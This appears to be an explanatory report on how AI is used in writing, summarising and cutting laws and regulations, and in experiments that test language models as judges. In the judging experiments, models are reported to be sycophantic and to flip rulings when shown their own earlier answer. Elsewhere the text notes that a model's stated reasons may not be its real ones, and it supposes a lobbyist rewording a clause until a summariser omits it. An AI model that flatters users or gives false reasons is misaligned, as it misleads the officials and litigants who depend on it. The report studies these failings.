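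Everyone who works for the House can compare two bills, but only staff who have taken an online course can compare a bill with existing law. The Clerk of the House reported 370 of these advanced users in December 2022. The Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2025) lists 474, and the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) lists "more than 400" in July 2026, plus over 70 Senate staff in a trial. The House employs thousands of people, so most of them still cannot use the comparison that would explain the tips amendment.

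That comparison would not have helped Greene either. The AI section, as Fox News quoted it, provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" AI rules for ten years. This was new text, not an edit to an existing law, so there was nothing to compare it with. The Clerk's office saw this problem early and added a viewer for whole bills, reasoning that free-standing provisions matter as much as amendments, but somebody still has to read them.

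### What happened when Congress tested AI summaries

Unlike the suite, an LLM can in principle explain in ordinary language what a clause does and whom it affects, but the largest known test of this in Congress went badly.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research arm, summarises bills and has a large backlog. In March 2024 its interim director told a House subcommittee that CRS was developing five AI models to help and hoped to use them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Legis1,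 a legislative data service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean that fewer than 90 met the standards. The two counts would fit if CRS summarised most bills more than once.

Some members were stunned, but the figure is hard to interpret. Neither account names the models or breaks down the failures. A summary that invented a new crime and one that left out a starting date would both have failed, although an editor could fix the second in a minute. It would also help to know how many first drafts by CRS's own analysts would pass without editing. Since the test ran for two years in a fast-moving field, many of the summaries probably came from models far weaker than those of late 2026. The result is a good reason not to publish unedited summaries from the models tested, but it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

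Donfried warned of outdated information, hallucinations, bias and distortions, and the tips amendment shows how outdated information could cause an error. Section 224 has contained the tips deduction only since July 2025, so an LLM trained before then and given just the amendment would have to guess what the $100 was for, and it might state its guess confidently. Giving it the comparative print as well should prevent this error. CRS's analysts already use the suite to speed up the summaries they write themselves.

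CRS has since divided the job into steps. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried said one early use of AI would be to tell analysts which bills are heading for the floor, so they can summarise those first. That would be useful but modest, because the House already publishes a weekly list of bills for the floor. She asked for $1.6 million a year for specialised, confidential models and five new staff. With funding, CRS could train an LLM on legislative data. It also plans to spend a year comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI.

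Most bills in the backlog never reach the floor, so analysts already cover much of what members vote on. The greater danger is that a hurried office will not wait for the analysts. Donfried advised members to come to CRS first, but staff can get a summary from a chatbot in seconds, and if it looks complete, they have little reason to open the bill.

Other countries have started with narrower tasks. France's tax administration adapted an open LLM, called LLaMandement, to write neutral summaries of the thousands of amendments proposed to budget bills. Its developers reported in 2024 that the summaries were about as sound as a specialist's. This task was easier than the one CRS set, because an amendment is much shorter than a bill and the model learned from summaries that officials had already written. The summaries also went to civil servants preparing the government's replies, who knew the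 subject and could spot mistakes. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used its Ulysses system largely to classify and find documents and to sort citizens' comments on bills. If Ulysses files a bill under the wrong subject, someone can move it, and the error doesn't mislead members about what the bill does when they vote.

### Longer laws and hidden favours

Even if AI can read bills well, it may not leave legislators better informed, because it may also give them more to read. Sanders and Schneier argued in a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security that AI will make laws longer and more intricate. They say Congress already wants such laws, and cite research on bills enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that major laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. A Congress that distrusts the president spells out the details so that agencies have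 less room to decide. The Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws in 2024, when it ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Until recently, a shortage of skilled drafters limited how much detail Congress could write, but LLMs remove much of that limit.

Decker found no rise in members' output since 2023, but the number of bills may be the wrong measure. Limited debate time restricts how many bills Congress can pass, but nothing restricts their length. If adding a clause takes a sponsor almost no effort, bills will probably get longer.

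Longer bills also make it easier to hide provisions. The political scientist Amy McKay calls small provisions that serve narrow interests "microlegislation". She studied 564 amendments to the 2009 health reform bill that a Senate committee considered, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments had gone straight into amendments, and a group's donations to senators on the committee improved an amendment's chances. The beneficiary is not always obvious. Sanders and Schneier describe a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of pupils' data. It appealed to privacy campaigners, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

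Sanders and Schneier imagine a system that automates this work. It would generate a huge number of possible amendments, estimate what each is worth to a client, predict which ones a reader would fail to notice, and plan how to win the votes. They were speculating about the complete system, but an LLM can already help predict what a reader would miss. If most congressional offices used the same model to summarise bills, a lobbyist could run a draft clause through that model and reword it until the summary left it out. Offices that had stopped reading the text would be easier to fool than before.

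AI can also help people find favours hidden in bills. Sanders and Schneier note that an AI reviewer could notice when an insurance bill lists the same disasters repeatedly but omits one of them in a single place. It could also look for loopholes. Those who hide favours have less of an advantage than it seems, because a favour has to escape every reader, and one who notices it can tell the rest. AI could let every journalist, campaign group and rival company check a 1,000-page bill overnight. However, they can do this only if the text is public before the vote, so AI makes waiting periods more valuable. Three days is too short for a member to read the budget bill carefully, but thousands of outsiders with good software could easily check it in that time.

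### What a member needs to know before voting

Greene's complaint suggests that a member's vote is informed if nothing in the bill would have changed it had she known about it. Members can cast an informed vote in this sense without reading most of a bill. But no single summary can make every member's vote informed, because a clause that would change Greene's vote might not interest another member.

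Ordinary summaries are especially likely to miss such clauses. The AI section took up two of 1,038 pages, so a 500-word summary that gave every page equal space would have given it about one word. A summary has to choose provisions by their effect rather than their length, and it should always mention those that have little to do with the bill's main subject. It also has to be specific, as the tips amendment shows.

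| What the member receives | What it tells her | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment | "$100" becomes "$200" in section 224 | What section 224 does |
| A comparative print | The tips deduction will shrink twice as fast above a certain income | Who loses, and how much |
| A vague summary | The bill "adjusts the phase-out of the tips deduction" | Whether the deduction gets bigger or smaller |
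| A good summary | Single workers earning over $150,000 lose part of the deduction, and those with $25,000 in tips lose all of it at $275,000 instead of $400,000 | Whether she agrees |

The good summary should also give the number of the clause, so that a sceptical aide can check it in a minute.

An LLM has one advantage over a printed summary, because a member can ask it questions. An office could keep a list of twenty things its member cares about and ask about them in every new version of a bill. The question "Does any part of this stop my state from making its own laws?" would very probably have led Greene's staff to page 278. The LLM has to quote the relevant clause in its answer, and a "no" deserves more suspicion than a "yes" because it comes with no clause to check. Asking a second model would catch some omissions.

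Whoever writes a bill's summary has a good deal of influence over the vote. Party leaders already send members descriptions of bills, which can't be expected to dwell on the awkward parts. Members' offices are now building their own tools. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, the chairman praised one from Representative Keith Self's office that summarises bills for less than a dollar each and recommends strategies for the floor. This is convenient, but a system designed to serve one member's politics should not write the summaries that everybody else relies on. Monique Priestley's worry about whether LLMs will be candid about AI applies to commercial chatbots, since the section Greene missed would have freed their makers from state regulation.

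Charlotte Lee, who worked on the Comparative Print Suite, told a House hearing in 2026 that Congress should provide its own neutral explanations, based on its official records. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* reports her argument that people otherwise depend on expensive subscription services or on AI models that draw on opinionated websites. The Congressional Research Service is well suited to this work because its analysts serve both parties. They could have an LLM draft the explanations, then correct them and publish them before the vote, starting with the bills most likely to pass.

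Lee also said that no AI system can be 100% accurate, and that Congress should let users judge uncertain results for themselves. CRS has been more cautious. It has a program that finds bills included in longer ones, which would help people trace the origin of a clause, but the Library of Congress, its parent body, does not yet consider the program authoritative enough to release to the public. The Comparative Print Suite is also closed to the public, although the Congressional Data Coalition has asked Congress to open it. Opening it would be an easy first step because the software already exists, and it would be useful because outsiders often find what members have missed.

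## Writing and cutting regulations with AI inside the executive

Federal agencies in the United States issue about 3,000 final rules a year, many times the number of laws that Congress passes. Writing a rule can take months or years, and so can repealing one, because the agency has to follow much the same procedure. Agencies have used AI for parts of this work for some time, but since 2025 some officials have wanted it to do most of the writing.

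### The steps of a rule

Suppose the Department of Transportation, which regulates gas pipelines, wants to let companies inspect certain emergency valves every two years instead of every year. Its staff have to find the existing rule, check that the statute allows the change, and gather evidence, such as how often companies find a stuck valve during annual inspections. They then write a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking. It includes the regulatory text, which is the wording that will go into the Code of Federal Regulations and might be only one sentence in this case. Most of the rest is a preamble, often very long, in which the department explains why it wants the change and what evidence supports it.

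The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews the more important proposals before publication. The public then comments, and the department answers the significant points in the preamble to the final rule. Anyone the rule harms, such as a town beside a pipeline, can ask a court to strike it down.

Sorting public comments is the best-established use of AI in rulemaking. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject, and says software now does this sorting quickly and rather well. The Treasury has reported a newer tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

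Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, which works on federal regulation, proposes that agencies not rely on an LLM where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all of them. Every step of rulemaking includes some work that is easy to check and some that is not.

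| Step | What AI can produce | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding rules to repeal | A list of duplicate or outdated rules | Whether a listed rule really is a duplicate | Which rules the software missed |
| Drafting the proposal | A preamble and regulatory text | Whether the text says "two years" | Whether the preamble omits evidence against the change |
| Sorting comments | Groups of comments, with summaries | Whether a summary matches a particular letter | Whether an important letter is missing |
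| Answering comments | A reply to each objection | Whether the reply makes sense | Whether anyone considered the objection |

### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the writing. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking. But one staffer recalled that it seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. A valve proposal with this fault would contain a long justification for changing the rule but not the new wording of the rule itself.

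A better prompt or a newer model would probably have supplied the missing text, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what AI can do. It is more worrying that someone chose this draft to show how well the method works.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a proposal should go from an idea to White House review in 30 days, because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. He also said, according to meeting notes, that "we don't even need a very good rule on XYZ", and he wanted many rules that were "good enough".

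This view is sensible for the many rules that only correct an address or remove an obsolete form, where a year's delay does more harm than a clumsy sentence. But the department also writes the rules that keep aircraft flying and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Staff told ProPublica that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. By then the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people would check more drafts.

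How far the plan has gone is unclear. ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Two senior federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Strategy* for 2026 and 2027 includes a tool for processing comments, automated searches for outdated rules and "AI-assisted rulemaking". An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated 26 August, requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the main text sets no minimum for the review, so a quick read might satisfy it.

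Outsiders may not know when an agency has used AI to draft a rule because, as Ascher has pointed out, it is unclear whether the law requires agencies to disclose this. In October 2025 the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four other federal bodies for records on AI in rulemaking, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Student Defense, which represents students, has sued the Education Department for records on whether it uses AI to analyse comments. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agency may let an LLM write a regulation.

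### Software that looks for rules to cut

The Transportation Department's plan followed a broader proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led. A July 2025 DOGE presentation obtained by The Washington Post proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE expected to save 93% of the working hours. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment, which would come to three seconds for the 300 comments on the tips regulations.

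*Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation, is more sympathetic and notes that the presentation repeatedly stressed the involvement of lawyers and policy staff. DOGE also argued that judges may find that some old rules go beyond what the law allows after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended the *Chevron* doctrine. Comparing thousands of rules with their statutes is slow, and an LLM could help by suggesting where to look. However, a lawyer cannot confirm in 12 minutes that a complicated rule lacks authority. According to Ascher and Lewis, the wave of repeals DOGE expected had not arrived by February 2026.

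Virginia went further in practice. Its Office of Regulatory Management, a four-person unit under Governor Glenn Youngkin, paid Vulcan Technologies $150,000 for a three-month trial in 2025. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35%* (2025) explains that Vulcan's software gathers state regulations and state and federal law, then divides them into separate provisions. Thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, then look for possible changes and draft them. According to Reason, Youngkin's July 2025 order required agencies to respond to the resulting report. Officials at each agency decided what to cut.

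Tanner Jones, Vulcan's chief executive, told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and carry out the will of elected officials. His argument has some force, since voters chose the governor and not the civil servants who write building rules. But a governor cannot personally review thousands of suggestions, and unless officials with relevant knowledge do so, power passes from civil servants to whoever decides what the software flags as unnecessary.

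### What Virginia saved

The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) claims that the office "streamlined" 35.7% of the state's regulatory requirements and is saving residents over $1.4 billion a year. AI can explain only a small part of this. Agencies had already reached 26.8% when the governor announced the AI review, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). His spokesman said AI had played no role in the first 25%, as Royal Examiner's *Youngkin Turns to AI to Cut More Red Tape Across Virginia Government* reports. That leaves 8.9 percentage points, or at most a quarter of the total, and some of those cuts were probably under way before the AI review produced any suggestions.

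The count is easy to misread. The office counted each "shall" or "must" as a requirement and gave partial credit for loosening one. Cutting a cosmetologist's compulsory training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, for example, counted as removing a third of a requirement. For the building code, officials estimated that their changes cut the cost of building a house by $24,102. They divided this by the $93,870 that experts say regulation adds, and claimed a 25.7% reduction. Some of the saving came from looser insulation standards, but a house with less insulation may cost more to heat.

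The housing and transportation departments accounted for 77% of the requirements removed, according to the office's table. Over 57,000 of the 119,784 came from outside documents that regulations had made binding, and agencies no longer enforced many of them. Deleting such rules is worthwhile, because a builder who reads one cannot know that nobody enforces it. But deleting a rule saves little money if people were already ignoring it, which is why Coglianese warned VPM News against judging deregulation by the number of pages or words removed.

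The AI trial led to more suggestions than changes. Vulcan's software scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and typically suggested shortening it by 10% to 50%, but many agencies ran out of time to act. The office also found that comparing regulations with statutes produced false positives. For example, a rule on school kitchens might cite only an education statute even though its authority comes partly from the state budget, so software could wrongly flag it as unauthorised. As far as is known, the office did not have an outside body check the $1.4 billion figure before publishing it. A simpler test of the AI would be to count how many of its suggestions agencies accepted and how many their lawyers rejected because the law required the rule.

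Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, has since abolished the office, according to *Show your work, governor* (2026), a Cardinal News opinion piece that criticizes her decision. Virginia's next review of its regulations may therefore have less central direction, whatever software the agencies use.

### Whose reasons are in the preamble?

An American agency that writes or repeals a rule has to explain why. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case on what this means, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the Transportation Department had not justified its 1981 repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. As Ascher and Lewis explain, an agency also fails this test if its explanation contradicts the evidence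 before it.

Courts generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, and the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later. A court will look for those reasons in the preamble, yet one attendee at the Transportation Department's demonstration recalled the presenter calling much of what goes into preambles "word salad".

In the valve example, the preamble might argue that annual inspections are wasteful because they rarely find a fault. Suppose the department's engineers had studied 40,000 inspections, found 12 stuck valves and advised the official in charge that inspecting every two years was safe. If she agreed, had an LLM turn their memo into a preamble and checked the result, the reasons would be the department's. But she might instead have asked the LLM for arguments for fewer inspections and signed whatever it wrote. The preamble could be identical, even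 though nobody at the department had weighed the evidence.

Officials adopt other people's drafts every day. A Transportation Secretary does not write preambles and may barely read them, and courts rarely ask officials how they reached a decision. This is good reason to think that AI drafting alone does not make a rule unlawful. But when a Secretary signs a staff draft, the engineers and lawyers behind it have normally considered the problem, and she can ask them why they rejected an alternative. An LLM's explanation for a choice may not be its real reason, and The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a problem for courts reviewing the rule.

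People also give reasons that are not their real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. So the best test seems to be whether an official with authority considered the evidence and actually holds the reasons in the preamble, whoever or whatever wrote them. Ascher and Lewis think the Act can plausibly be read to require this sort of human involvement, though they call their analysis provisional.

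Writing also helps officials find out whether their reasons are good. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An engineer explaining in writing why two years is safe, for example, might notice that none of the 40,000 inspections took place near the sea, where valves corrode faster.

A ruling on cancelled grants shows how a court may treat an agency that adopts AI output without much thought. In 2025 DOGE staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth roughly $100 million. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873, because the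 event affected Black civil rights. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon found the cancellations unconstitutional and ruled that DOGE had no authority to direct them, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers merely provided context. The judge replied that the classifications were "the Government's own" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). The case did not concern a regulation or decide what counts as a reasoned preamble. But the same principle would be awkward for an agency that relies on the staff-draft argument, because if it adopts Gemini's good reasons by signing the preamble, it also adopts any inspection study that Gemini invented.

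The prompts were important evidence in that case. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on an LLM should explain how it prompted the model and checked the results, as agencies already must explain the mathematical models behind their rules. Under the Transportation Department's AI policy, prompts and outputs are automatically deleted after seven days. Staff must first copy anything that counts as an official record into a proper filing system. If they forget, the department may later be unable to show whether an official asked Gemini which valve policy was best or asked it to justify fewer inspections.

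### Comments written and read by AI

AI makes it much easier to send comments as well as to read them. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving over 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen. The comments may not have decided the vote, but producing them by hand would have cost far more.

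A resident who asks a chatbot to explain a proposal and help her write a comment is taking part as the procedure intends, but submitting comments in the names of people who never agreed to them is fraud. Ryan Calo told McQue that agencies may start to ignore comments if they cannot tell which are real, and people with a genuine stake would then lose their say.

Agencies could reduce the damage by judging comments on their arguments instead of counting them. They have to respond to significant arguments, so 20,000 letters making the same point need only one good answer. Some of the new tools seem to encourage counting. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to classify each commenter as for, against or neutral, and that the Transportation Department uses it to detect sentiment. Totals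 based on these labels are easy to inflate. An engineer's letter about corroded valves would also be counted as one more "against", although it might be the only letter that should change the rule.

If staff read 200 of 20,000 comments at random, they would get a fair idea of how often the software makes mistakes, but they would have only a 1% chance of reading the engineer's letter. They should also read every comment that does not closely resemble any other. Ascher suggests testing an LLM on comments from past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, which would show whether the LLM tends to miss unusual comments.

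A company could use AI to generate thousands of objections, and the agency could use AI to generate thousands of replies, without anyone having read either. This might change less than it seems, according to an article in Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, because agencies largely settle a rule before asking for comments, interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, and contractors already do much of the reading. This is a fair description of how large companies use the process, but they have other ways of reaching officials, while a town beside a pipeline may have only its comment letter.

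Contractors and civil servants can also summarise comments badly, and a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may be unlawful. An LLM makes it easier to skew summaries deliberately, since the prompt would take only a few seconds to write. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told a panel that officials could instruct AI to ignore every comment that mentions race, Government Executive reported. He was describing a risk, not a known case.

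### The UAE's self-updating law

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan for using AI in lawmaking. On 14 April 2025 its Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system and a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it, according to *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025). The system would link the country's laws, regulations and court rulings with data from government services. AI would look for gaps and conflicts, draft new rules, predict their effects, monitor the results and propose amendments.

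If a law made restaurants renew their licences in person every year, the system might find from licensing records that a third of restaurants renew late, and from court records that many challenge their fines. It could then draft an amendment allowing online renewal, estimate its effect, and count late renewals after the change. An American agency might need years to do the same.

But fewer late renewals would not prove that the amendment worked. Some of the worst offenders might have gone out of business, or a new reminder service might have started that month. The system can only measure what the government's databases record, and officials have to choose which measures count as success.

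When the UAE government announced the system, it forecast that lawmaking would become up to 70% faster. This could mean taking 70% less time, which would reduce ten months to three, or working at 1.7 times the speed, which would reduce ten months to about six. The UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) instead mentions a reduction "from months to weeks". According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, the white paper that the government presented at Davos in January 2026 was still mostly about plans, and ranked coherence and clarity above "faster law". Neither account includes a measured time saving.

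The government says people will approve and issue the laws, and the white paper promises that an authorised person will remain in command at every critical point. However, the General Secretariat wants the system to monitor and "immediately" enforce rules through direct links to government databases. A minister who approves a licensing law has not reviewed the fine that software then imposes on a particular restaurant. Human control also gives voters little power over laws in the UAE, where they choose only half of a national council that can advise on laws but not block them.

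A legal system can change too often, even if every amendment is sound. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects businesses to face faster shifts in regulation and closer monitoring. A large bank can buy software to track weekly amendments, but a restaurant owner who learned the rules in March might be breaking them by June.

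## What experiments show about language models as judges

To test whether LLMs could decide court cases, researchers have begun giving them case files that human judges have decided, changing one detail at a time and comparing the rulings. In these tests, the best models apply a clear rule more consistently than judges do. It is much harder to tell whether the models judge well, because the cases that reach appeal courts rarely have an agreed answer.

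### What an experiment can score

Suppose a shopper slips on spilled milk in a supermarket, breaks her wrist and sues. She says the milk had been there for 20 minutes, but the manager says five. If there is no jury, the judge first has to decide whom to believe. He then has to choose the right legal rule, read any statute that applies, compare the case with precedents and decide whether the shop took reasonable care.

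| Step | In the milk case | What an experiment can score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Had the milk been there for 20 minutes or five? | Whether the ruling fits the written file, but not whether a witness told the truth |
| Choosing the rule | Must the shop pay for every fall, or only if it was careless? | Whether the model picks the rule that courts there use |
| Reading the statute | Did she sue within the two years the law allows? | Whether the answer is right |
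| Comparing precedents | Is this more like a puddle left for half an hour, or a bottle that broke a minute earlier? | Whether changing the precedent changes the ruling |
| Weighing an open standard | Was 20 minutes too long? | How closely the answer matches other people's |

Lawyers call the two-year limit a rule because it fixes in advance what people have to do, and they call reasonable care a standard because somebody has to judge it case by case. A test of a rule can have an answer key, but a test of a standard mostly measures agreement and consistency. Nearly all the experiments start from a written summary of the facts, so they don't test how well a model establishes the facts from evidence, which decides many real trials.

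### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In an earlier study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had decided the same appeal.

The file came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent. A judge who cared only about the law would uphold the decision whenever it agreed with precedent, while one who cared only about the defendant would ignore precedent.

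GPT-4o came close to the first type. Precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not, as with the students. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which summarizes the work, reports that the model's responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

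The finding about GPT-4o is firmer than the one about judges because researchers can run a model as often as they like. The 31 judges were split among four versions, so only about eight saw each one, and one judge deciding differently would have changed the result for that version by 12 or 13 percentage points.

### A car accident

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a newer model, GPT-5, and a more routine case. A driver crashes while giving a friend a lift, and the friend sues for his injuries. The court has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Some states apply a rule, traditionally that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others apply a standard, under which the law comes from the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which might be the state where both friends live. Posner and Saran varied whether the court had a rule or a standard, which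 party deserved sympathy and where the accident happened.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a case that 61 federal judges had also decided, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The judges ruled inconsistently, and some of their rulings contained factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

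GPT-5's perfect score is narrow evidence because the test covered one legal question about one accident. Federal judges often leave technical points like this to their clerks, so the test may have compared GPT-5 with people who were out of practice. The original experiment was public before GPT-5 existed, so it may have been in the model's training data. But a model that had only memorised an answer would probably have got some of the versions wrong, so GPT-5 seems to have applied the law.

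### Is strict rule-following a defect?

Posner thinks experienced judges have learned when following a rule to the letter would be unjust, and that a model that never departs from the rules lacks this skill, so he does not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Law students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran doubt that people want the law applied strictly in many cases.

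Judges disagreed about how strictly to apply the law long before AI. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the US Supreme Court threw out a prisoner's appeal by five votes to four. A judge had told him that he had 17 days to file, but the statute allowed only 14, and he filed on the sixteenth day. The majority applied the deadline as Congress wrote it, while the dissenters thought it intolerable to punish a man for believing a judge. GPT-4o would probably have sided with the majority.

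The argument from experience is also weaker than it seems. Judges know more than students, but they may have picked up bad habits along with wisdom, and it is hard to see why treating a war criminal more gently because he seems likeable would be wise. In the accident case, judges departed from the law not only under the standard, which gave them discretion, but also under the rule, which gave them none. They did so somewhat less often under the rule, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. At least some of the departures therefore look like mistakes.

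Posner's other explanation for the models' behaviour is more convincing. LLMs learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges present their rulings as what the law required, whatever their private reasons. He calls this the "official story". A model trained on these opinions would naturally follow the law more strictly than the judges who wrote them. As with bills and regulations, the reasons a model gives for a ruling may not be the real ones.

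In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) goes further and argues that even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's rulings would not be judging, because its predictions would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection concerns the legitimacy of machine judges more than their performance, and no experiment could answer it. Posner feels similarly about close calls. He told his audience that he would want a person, not an LLM, to "flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result.

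### Swayed by the better advocate

A judge should listen to the lawyers on both sides without simply rewarding the more skilful one. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how well LLMs do this. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 short arguments. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, each a model with a particular setting, such as how much it reasons before answering. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and picked a winner.

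Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side. If only the merits counted, it would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that half:

> persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of times each of two advocates beat the other, and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means it made no difference who argued, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

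Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the best advocate, usually GPT-5.1, faced the worst, usually GPT-4o, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. With large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, the best advocate beat the worst about 66% to 79% of the time.

Some of this persuadability is healthy, because a judge should be open to argument. When the researchers gave an advocate model the lawyers' arguments from the real case, it beat a copy of itself without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The judges were apparently responding partly to legal substance. But a low persuadability score can also mean that a judge cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was the least persuadable when set to reason as little as possible, yet it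 changed its ruling in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped only the order of the two sides.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on that test, changing its ruling in 11% of cases, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1 and 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are high given that the change to the input had no legal meaning, but the cases were hard by design, and the models would probably change their rulings less often in easy ones.

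Models can also change their decisions when someone disagrees. In a separate test, each model decided a case without any arguments and then received one for the opposite side. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the argument, but in 55% when it also contained the model's earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Presenting both sides together largely removes the problem, so a court that used an LLM should never let one party argue with it alone.

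No human judges took part, so nobody knows whether these models are easier to sway than a judge facing an expensive barrister. Even experts disagree about which arguments are strong, and two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments chose the same one in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but neither shared the models' view that GPT-4o was the weakest.

### What counts as reasonable

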